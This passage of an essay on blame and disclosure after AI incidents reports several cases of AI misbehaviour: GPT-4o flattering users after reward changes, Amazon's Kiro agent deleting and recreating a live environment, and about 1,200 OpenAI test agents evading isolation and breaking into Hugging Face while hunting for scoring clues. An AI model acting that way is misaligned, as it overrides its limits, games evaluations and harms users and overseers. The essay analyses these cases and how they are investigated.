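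The disagreement matters for the employee, because forgetting a step is an ordinary error and knowingly skipping a working safeguard may not be. Cherny said the team had not done one of its manual steps correctly, which could mean either. Paz was inferring from the leaked package. Anthropic can check its own records, but it had a commercial reason to prefer the milder version, since it sells Claude Code to large companies and was preparing to go public.

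Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, attributed the "process errors" to the very rapid release cycle around Claude Code. A search for someone to blame would probably not have identified that cause. Managers set the pace of releases, so Smith came close to admitting that the pressure came from above. Cherny's team added automation and planned to have Claude check the results of each deployment, but these changes did not slow the releases down.

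Declining to blame anyone also did not guarantee that the process would be fixed. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic removed that version and took the code down, but neither step would prevent a later release from including the same kind of file, which happened 13 months later.

### Postmortems that name nobody

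The fullest public accounts are of failures in which nobody seriously suspected an individual. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the model learns to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

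OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and some of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". It finished the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

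The review names no one, but it does disclose that staff had noticed something and the company had overridden them, which a company defending itself might have left out. The developer Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first post on the subject "relatively thin", said that this one resembled a good outage postmortem. It will also have been useful to OpenAI's testers, because it confirmed that their impressions had been right and said that the company would let such impressions block future launches. But OpenAI's use of "we" covers people in very different positions, protecting both the engineer who added the reward signal and whoever had the authority to stop the launch and chose not to. A just-culture panel could easily call the decision to launch an honest misjudgement, but it would at least ask who made it and what they knew.

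Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025, after users had complained for weeks about poor answers from Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that outside developers thought the incident showed how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic's log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and published the postmortem five days later.

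Intent was in question here too, but the suspect was the company. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Customers cannot verify that, but engineers outside the company can at least use the technical detail to judge whether three such bugs would produce the users' complaints.

A third Anthropic case is closer to the pharmacy edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes. One was a new sentence in the system prompt telling the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The team tested it internally for several weeks, saw no harm and released it on 16 April. When users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set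 of tests. One test showed a drop of 3 per cent, and Anthropic took the sentence out on 20 April. Another change contained a bug that had passed several human and automated reviews.

A second approval, which the pharmacy company lacks, would not catch every bad edit. A reviewer who thought about medicines would have caught an order never to mention doubts about them. A 100-word limit looks harmless, and only measurement showed that it wasn't. If Anthropic had looked for the person who wrote the limit, it would have found someone who had followed the procedure. Instead, it now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit.

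Failures like these are easier to forgive because nobody is known to have broken a rule, no outsider had accused an employee of acting on purpose, and the damage was mostly to the quality of answers.

### Amazon's dispute over "user error"

At Amazon, the argument was about whether to blame staff or an AI tool for an outage. Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, went down in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a February 2026 *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that such outages were small but entirely foreseeable.

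Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The outage had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, thereby conceding that they were involved. The two sides also disagreed about a second incident, which Amazon said had not affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

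Most of the December facts are therefore not in dispute. Someone had more permissions than they should have, and Kiro was in use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had a human operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve their changes. Amazon called the failure a user's error, but after the outage it addressed a gap in its process by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, which points to the same gap.

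It is still unclear whether the agent made the damage more likely. Amazon could test this by giving experienced engineers and many runs of the agent the same task and permissions in a copy of the system, then counting how often the engineers and the agent decide to delete everything. If engineers almost never do, the agent contributed to the outage whatever the permissions were. Amazon's post contains no such comparison.

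A second round followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that an internal document had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved code written by AI and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have.

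The deletion may have removed an inconvenient finding or corrected a wrong one, and outsiders cannot tell which. The cloud-cost consultant Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, took the harsher view that Amazon was sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. Quinn notes that Amazon normally handles outages well and does not publish rebuttals about routine ones. This is sharply worded opinion, but Amazon does have an incentive to protect Kiro because it sells the tool to customers. An engineer who follows a tool's advice after managers have pressed everyone to use it has a strong claim under the substitution test, and "user error" poorly describes what went wrong.

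### Whether naming a person hides a process gap

Critics claim that blaming an individual hides the fact that a check was missing. The table lists the cause each company gave next to the change it announced.

| Incident | Cause the company gave | Change it announced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee who did not ask | Removed the line |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Inadequate tests and a wrong decision to launch | Behaviour problems can block a launch |
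| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised edit that got round review | Stricter review, published prompts, constant monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | An update that revived old instructions | Deleted the old code and restructured the system |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Changes to internal processes |
| AWS, December 2025 | User error with access controls | Mandatory peer review |
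| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | An engineer who followed bad AI advice, and systems that let the error spread | Updated internal guidance |
| Claude Code leak, March 2026 | A manual release step | More automation |
| Claude Code quality, March–April 2026 | Three product changes | Tests for every prompt change |

The explanation that focused most on an individual came with the smallest fix, and the same kind of failure recurred within three months, as the critics would predict. But "hides" is too strong even for that case, because Babuschkin did mention the reviewers. The employee's history with a rival company was just more newsworthy. Amazon blamed a user and identified the faulty permissions in the same sentence. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who lost a live database while using Claude Code, publicly accepted the blame for relying on the agent too much and identified the safety checks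 that should have prevented the loss. Naming a person seems to draw attention away from the process without hiding it completely.

Nine incidents at four companies also do not show that the style of explanation had any effect. A company with weak reviews may be more likely both to blame individuals and to have repeated failures. The sample includes only failures that journalists noticed and depends on what the companies chose to publish, so the table omits any firm that quietly dismissed an engineer and announced nothing.

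Outsiders also see only the published account, which may differ from how the company treated the person. xAI may have been gentle in private with the employee it described in February, and a company that publishes a model postmortem could still give its author a bad performance review. Staff know how the person was treated, and that affects their willingness to speak up more than the announcement does. Outsiders can check little besides whether the failure recurs. Failures have recurred after process-centred explanations too, as with the two Claude Code leaks.

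### Whether it can never be an individual's fault

Cherny's sentence is good advice for a team reviewing a mistake, but it cannot be a general rule because some failures are deliberate. The ByteDance intern admitted to stopping a colleague's programs on purpose. Better access controls would have made that harder, but the intern would still have been responsible for the decision.

"The process, the culture, or the infra" includes hiring, access rights and the handling of grievances, so even sabotage exposes a weakness in one of them. Recognizing this is useful for prevention, but a rule that covers every possible incident cannot help a company decide whether a particular person should keep their access. Cherny's post began by saying that "mistakes happen", and the most natural reading is that the rule applies to mistakes. On that reading the rule is sound, but someone must first establish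 that the event was a mistake.

Anthropic was very probably right to blame its process rather than a person for the Claude Code leak. Including a debugging file by accident is a known kind of mistake, the same product had leaked before, and a thief would rather keep stolen code than give it to every competitor at once. Still, an employee with a grudge could have released exactly the same package. Anthropic presumably looked at its release records before expressing full trust, but it has not described such a check in its public statements. It could easily have added that it examines the records after every incident and found no sign of intent in this one.

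xAI's statement in May left intent out in a different way. "Unauthorized" describes permission and not purpose. The word fits a saboteur, and it fits equally well an employee who thought the change would please the boss or who was in a hurry. A security team could have had good reasons for saying no more. Disciplinary or legal proceedings may have been under way, and identifying the person during a wave of public anger could have put them in danger. None of those reasons would have prevented xAI from announcing, once its "thorough investigation" was over, whether it had found an intention to do harm.

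## When sharing information with investigators is treated as misconduct

xAI told the public what somebody had done to Grok's prompt in May 2025, but not who had done it. At OpenAI in October 2026, the position was the reverse. The company had dismissed three safety researchers whose names were public, and it would not say exactly what they had done. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders whom OpenAI had invited in to investigate a serious AI incident. Korbak says that OpenAI gave those communications as the reason for the dismissal.

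### The break-in and the outside inquiry

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that joined the attack were mainly looking for clues about how the test would be scored. Koch and two co-authors point out in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

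On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The three planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and then to fill gaps they had pointed out, which brought the total to six days.

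The investigators began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit they had about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

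OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. All seven were about the agents and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. It therefore could not judge the people who ran the agents.

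OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing. They wrote that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

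In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stood by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, and any evaluator that can enter only by invitation will face the same pressure. Such an inquiry also needs staff who are willing to answer questions, but the terms mostly concerned what the investigators could see and publish. An OpenAI researcher who read the terms would not have learned which answers were safe to give.

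### Two accounts of the dismissals

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' written reasoning readable by monitors. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

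A week later the three replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they acted within the company's working norms and that their dismissals have frightened former colleagues. OpenAI answered within hours. It stood by its decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its finding, after what it called a thorough investigation, that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The accounts compare as follows:

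| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pattern of misconduct, with a number of policy violations | Korbak, Balesni and Wang each report a different reason given to them |
| Contact with outsiders | Has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident | Within the mandates of their jobs |
| State of the rules | Clear | "Being developed in real time" during the investigation |
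| Whether safety concerns played a part | No, and it does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests |
| What remains undisclosed | A "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three have described | Rumours that nobody put to them before they left |

The last row matters most for judging between them. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its investigation uncovered more than the three had disclosed. OpenAI has not described the rest. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said only that its work required "a high degree of trust".

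Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called a meeting and said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and that a guard then took Korbak's badge and escorted Korbak out. Korbak says OpenAI cited communication with METR as the reason, aloud but not in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Koch quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI's explanation was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni says that they checked in with their managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, that they believed senior people supported the cross-company work, and that board members and senior executives knew about it.

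Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was that Wang had opened an executive's email. The case had little to do with METR. Wang had permission to access the executive's email for recruiting, and says they asked the IT department to remove the access when the work ended. IT did not, and Wang could not log out of the account. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as Wang's own, with nothing to tell them apart. Wang says they opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

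Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for a 1 September article in *The Information* about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns that it made the model harder to monitor. They say that they do not know who the source was and had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. The argument about motive is reasonable but not conclusive, since people sometimes leak against their own interests. OpenAI's published statements do not accuse them of this leak. The letter also mentions an allegation about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

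Later in October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had disappearing messages switched on. It also reported that the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. METR's whole inquiry relied on confidential OpenAI material, so they presumably mean that they shared nothing beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

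On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. It cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers said OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier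 letter from Casar on 31 August.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a reply from OpenAI, a lawsuit by any of the three, or a review by the board or the bodies they had written to. Any of these may be under way in private. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors it would host.

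### Four kinds of disclosure

People arguing about this case use "leak", "whistleblower" and "breach" for conduct that may have been none of those things. This section distinguishes four kinds of disclosure, with an example of each from the pharmacy company. Suppose the company has invited an outside assessor to examine how the 2:10 edit went live.

| Kind | What defines it | At the pharmacy company |
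|---|---|---|
| Authorised disclosure | Somebody entitled to do so has approved the recipient and the material | An engineer gives the assessor the prompt's edit history, as a manager asked |
| Whistleblowing | A person goes outside the approved channels on purpose, to report a danger or wrongdoing to somebody who may act on it | After managers ignore two warnings, the engineer tells a medicines regulator that nobody reviews prompt edits |
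| Careless handling | A person breaks a rule on handling information, or exposes it by accident, without intending it to reach anyone unauthorised | The engineer sends the assessor a folder that also contains customers' names |
| Leaking | A person knowingly gives confidential information to somebody with no right to it, for a purpose other than reporting a danger or wrongdoing | The engineer shows the prompt to a friend at a rival company |

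A company that follows a just culture would treat careless handling of information like any other mistake, and could discipline a leaker. Whistleblowing is harder to deal with because the whistleblower is often accusing the company itself, and the law may forbid the company to punish them regardless of its own policy.

The need-to-know rule is harder to apply in an outside inquiry, because it works best when somebody can list in advance what a task requires, and investigators often can't do that until they have seen some of the material. Wijk and colleagues needed to know how OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts, since a search for known signs of intrusion will miss unknown ones. Somebody on the staff had to explain the selection, and so help the outsiders work out what was missing. A security officer who had approved only the 285 transcripts might call that explanation an unapproved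 disclosure, even though an investigator would call it helpful.

Conversations can also move outside the agreed scope. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took on tasks from each other. Wijk and colleagues did not pursue the point because training was out of scope. The remark still appears in the published report, which OpenAI could redact, and nobody publicly objected. But the researcher had to decide mid-conversation whether a remark about training was allowed, and a written scope of seven questions would not have settled that.

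Several of the people involved also had more than one role. Greenblatt was an authorised investigator for METR during the six days. Before and after that, he was a researcher at another organisation whom OpenAI's safety staff might well consult about their own work. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for companies including OpenAI. If the Signal chats with Greenblatt were about the transcripts, OpenAI may have approved sharing that content with him but not over Signal, which would make the offence careless handling. If they were about unreleased model designs, the METR agreement would not have covered them, and the researchers would have needed separate permission. The subject and dates of the chats are not public.

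Permission to share information may be informal. An executive who tells a researcher that a cross-company project is a good idea may mean only that the project should go ahead, while the researcher thinks they can also send a draft to another company. Both can remember the conversation honestly and still disagree about whether the disclosure was authorised.

The lawmakers' letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", and Koch's article also treats the case as one about whistleblowing. The researchers' own defence is slightly different. They say they stayed within their jobs, which would make what they shared authorised disclosure, whereas a whistleblower deliberately goes outside the job. The label may help them politically and may matter in court, but accepting it would mean conceding that they went outside their jobs, which they deny. It fits better if OpenAI dismissed them for warnings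 they gave inside the company, as Balesni's view of the motive suggests, but OpenAI rejects this and no public document confirms it.

### The security argument

OpenAI has published so little to support its position that the position is easy to underrate. The material was sensitive. The transcripts recorded how hundreds of agents broke into another company, and they included the raw reasoning of an unreleased OpenAI model. A rival could learn from that reasoning how OpenAI trains its models, or use it to train its own. METR's technical contact needed to know a good deal about this material to do the job, and so could do a lot of damage by sharing the wrong part.

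OpenAI's right to redact also works only if OpenAI knows what the outsiders have received. If a researcher explains an unreleased design to an assessor in a private chat, nobody else at the company can weigh the risk, and the assessor may not realise that they should not repeat it. A company that discovers this will probably give the next assessors less information. People who want outside inquiries to continue therefore also have reason to want staff to keep to the agreed channels.

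Balesni's work carried a further risk. A company negotiating limits on models that nobody can monitor may have to reveal which designs it is considering. Removing sensitive details from a document helps, but a competitor can still learn a lot just from knowing which designs OpenAI wants restricted.

A good motive doesn't remove these dangers. Safety researchers disagree about which secrets the public needs to know, and a company with thousands of staff can't let each of them decide alone. Someone working for a foreign government could also cite safety as the reason for talking to outsiders. The same week as the dismissals, OpenAI's security staff found the recorder hidden in the executive conference room. No public evidence connects the recorder to the three researchers, but it shows that the company had some reason to fear insiders.

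Disappearing messages add to the problem because they remove evidence that might have cleared the people who sent them. By the end of August, members of Congress were already asking OpenAI about its security incidents, which gave the company a strong reason to want records kept. A pattern of breaches can also justify a response that no single breach would. A manager should talk to a researcher who sends one file through the wrong channel, but has reason to expect it to happen again if the researcher has done it five times after being told to stop. OpenAI says it found a pattern, although it has not said how many breaches it counted or whether anyone had warned the three.

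Finally, OpenAI may be unable to give details without revealing the information it wants to protect or publishing allegations about named people who might sue, so its silence does not suggest that it lacks evidence.

This argument strongly supports strict rules, an investigation and quick suspension of access. It supports dismissal less strongly because, as in the pharmacy example, dismissal calls for far more certainty than suspension. A mistake would also do harm beyond the three people. After seeing what happened to Korbak, the next technical contact may clear every answer with a lawyer first, and investigators with six days on the premises would then get through far fewer questions.

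Koch also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for sharing it. On 12 September Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and two days before the dismissals OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord under which companies would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accusation assumes that the sharing was of the kind OpenAI had promised, which is the point in dispute. A company can promise evaluators access and still dismiss an employee for sharing information that the promise didn't cover.

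### Was there a clear rule, and did they know it?

OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it does not quote them in its public statements. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing policies as it went along. Both could be right, because a general ban on giving confidential information to outsiders can be clear even if nobody has worked out how it applies to an employee whose task is to give it to certain outsiders.

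In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had checked for sensitive material and then shown to three outside researchers for comment. He called this normal practice at OpenAI. OpenAI's defenders can argue that after 2024 every safety researcher there knew that showing documents to outsiders could get them fired. Its critics can reply that if two sets of researchers, two years apart, sincerely thought the same practice was normal, the company had not explained its rule well. Both arguments rest mostly on the word of people who lost their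 jobs, but if their accounts are accurate, the critics' argument is stronger.

The researchers' own account suggests that they knew some disclosures were forbidden. Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and the letter says that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood. This care does not show whether they knew that a particular disclosure was forbidden. The dated text of the policies and any message in which one of the three asked for permission would answer most of that question, and OpenAI presumably has both.

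Wang's case needs no special policy, because anyone would know not to read an executive's private email. The dispute is about whether Wang opened it by accident.

### Would a colleague have done the same?

The substitution test is easier to apply to some of this conduct than to the rest. Talking to METR was not unusual, since nine OpenAI researchers did so at some length during the inquiry. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak simply for talking to METR often, the test would favour Korbak, because anyone else in that job would have done the same.

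Applying the test to the private chats requires more information. OpenAI could count how many of its researchers used Signal with outside colleagues that summer, how many had disappearing messages on, and how many it disciplined. If most researchers used Signal this way and only these three lost their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. If only these three did, the letter's claim that they followed normal working practice would look much weaker. The fact that three people left at once doesn't show which is true, since they may have shared the habit with the whole safety team or only with each other.

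According to Wang, almost any colleague could have made the same mistake, because two people's messages arrived unlabeled in one inbox and anyone who opens dozens of emails a day would eventually open the wrong one. The deeper fault would be a gap in the IT department's process, which left the access in place after Wang had asked for its removal. Investigators could check each part of this against tickets and login records in about an hour. The explanation fails if the records show that Wang opened several emails over some weeks rather than just one.

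### Did anyone conceal anything?

Wang's prompt report counts in their favour, and a company that wants staff to own up to accidents should be very slow to punish someone who did. If the account is complete, the lesson for the next person who opens the wrong email is to close it and say nothing. The European Union wrote the aviation rules described earlier to prevent that outcome. OpenAI's claim to have found more than the three disclosed could change this assessment, but outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to Wang or only to the others. It is also not public whether OpenAI would have known about the email without Wang's report.

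The disappearing messages are the best public evidence of concealment, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because many people who work on sensitive subjects use them routinely to limit what a lost or stolen phone would reveal. As with the unreviewed edits at the pharmacy company, their value as evidence depends on how common they are among honest staff. If, for illustration, 80 per cent of researchers who leaked and 40 per cent of those who had not leaked used disappearing messages, finding that a researcher used them would only double the odds that the researcher had leaked.

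Checking personal phones extends the chilling effect of monitoring to devices the company does not own and to what staff write to outside investigators. However, it may have been the only way to find the chats, and the three may have agreed to it.

Either person in a Signal chat can switch on the disappearing-message timer, so the fact that it is on does not show who chose it. Neither side has published the date it was switched on. The timer would mean little if one of the three had set it years earlier for every conversation, but it would be much more serious if somebody switched it on in the week OpenAI began asking questions.

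## Keeping the safety inquiry and the security inquiry apart

The dispute at OpenAI is partly about which conversations with investigators the company could later use against its staff, and neither side has published a document that settled this beforehand. The main proposal for settling it is to run separate safety and security inquiries and protect only what people tell the safety team. Written rules would determine when a case goes to the security team and what information goes with it.

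American aviation and English healthcare already have roughly this arrangement, backed by laws and public agencies. An AI company that copied it would lack that backing.

### How aviation and healthcare divide the work

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme the following April. Because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, it decided it would get more reports if someone else received them. NASA can't punish pilots, so it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since August 1975.

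The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identities of people who file safety reports. Each form has a strip with the sender's name, so that NASA can contact them with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA says nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

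The programme gives pilots two protections. The FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against them. If it learns of the same violation in another way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the penalty in some cases. The limits are as follows:

| What the report describes | Does NASA remove the names? | Can the FAA use the report to punish someone? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
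|---|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | Yes | No | Yes, if the pilot files within 10 days and has had no violation in the past five years |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No | No |
| An accident | No, the report goes to the accident investigators and the FAA | Yes | No |
| A crime | No, the report goes to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes | No |

The 10-day reporting period starts at the violation, or when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The waiver also excludes events that reveal a lack of competence. An accident report loses its confidentiality even if nobody did anything wrong, and NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes.

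An AI company could learn most from the row on deliberate violations. A pilot who knowingly skips a checklist can lose their licence if the FAA hears about it from a colleague, but the FAA can't use the pilot's own report. Similarly, a company can promise not to use an engineer's interview as evidence without promising that the engineer will keep their job.

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board normally has priority over other federal investigators. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Board to give up that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, notifies it that circumstances "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, a standard well short of proof. The Board can still continue its own investigation, and the agencies must exchange information promptly. If a federal law-enforcement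 agency tells the Board that it only suspects such an act, the Board keeps its priority but must ensure that evidence of the crime is preserved.

Congress added this rule in 2000. After TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, the FBI and the Board investigated at the same time and often clashed, until the FBI found no evidence of a crime and the Board traced the explosion to a fuel tank. The decision to transfer a case isn't neutral, because the Attorney General makes it and also heads the department that includes the FBI. But the decision has to come from a named official, and the safety inquiry continues after the transfer.

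The Board has also shown that a safety inquiry can finish without settling intent. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999, the Board nearly handed the case to the FBI within weeks but kept it after Egypt objected. In 2002 it concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but it did not determine why he made them. Egypt continued to blame a mechanical fault.

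Since October 2023, the Health and Care Act 2022 has barred England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) from disclosing the interviews, notes and other material it holds for an investigation, a protection known as "safe space". Unauthorised disclosure is a crime. HSSIB may disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety, and the High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety. The protection doesn't cover a hospital's own copies of its records, so the police can still ask the hospital for them.

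### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus with 150 people on board into the French Alps. The crash was an exception to the usual inference that a pilot would not deliberately crash a plane while on board. Two days later, the Marseille prosecutor, relying on the cockpit recording, announced that the co-pilot had done it on purpose. *The New York Times* had already reported what was on the recording.

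The French safety investigators continued their inquiry, although the criminal question was nearly settled and the main suspect was dead. Their final report, in March 2016, confirmed that the act was deliberate and planned. It also found that several doctors had treated the co-pilot in the preceding months, and that one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None had told the aviation authorities. German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public outweighed a patient's confidentiality. The co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly and his income. The investigators recommended clearer rules for doctors, support from fellow pilots, and ways to reduce the financial loss for pilots who become unfit to fly.

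The Germanwings crash is good evidence for keeping a safety inquiry open after investigators find intent. A purely criminal inquiry would have had little reason to study pilots' insurance. The safety inquiry was worth continuing because the next pilot with the same illness would face the same reasons to hide it.

The case also shows a risk of confidentiality, which helped to keep a danger from people who could have acted on it. A safety team needs an exception for continuing danger, like HSSIB's, and must explain the exception before anyone speaks to the team. The leak of the recording shows that a confidentiality rule may fail within two days when public interest is intense.

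The French investigators had a cockpit recording of the captain trying to break down the door. The pharmacy company would find it harder to establish intent, because an honest engineer could have written the sentence in its prompt log.

### The Lucy Letby case

People still disagree about whether there was a crime in the Letby case. Juries convicted Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. She is serving 15 whole-life terms and denies the crimes. The Court of Appeal twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024. In February 2025 a panel of specialists working with the defence contradicted the prosecution's trial experts, saying it had found no medical evidence of murder and attributing the deaths and injuries to natural causes or poor care.

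Letby's lawyers have asked the Criminal Cases Review Commission to send her convictions back to the Court of Appeal. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the commission instructed the Metropolitan Police on 17 July 2026 to make enquiries about one aspect of the original investigation, and the force opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Its officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from the witness's evidence. On 20 November, when the convictions still stood, IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reported that the lawyers had asked for an urgent review over alleged failures to disclose concerns about another prosecution expert.

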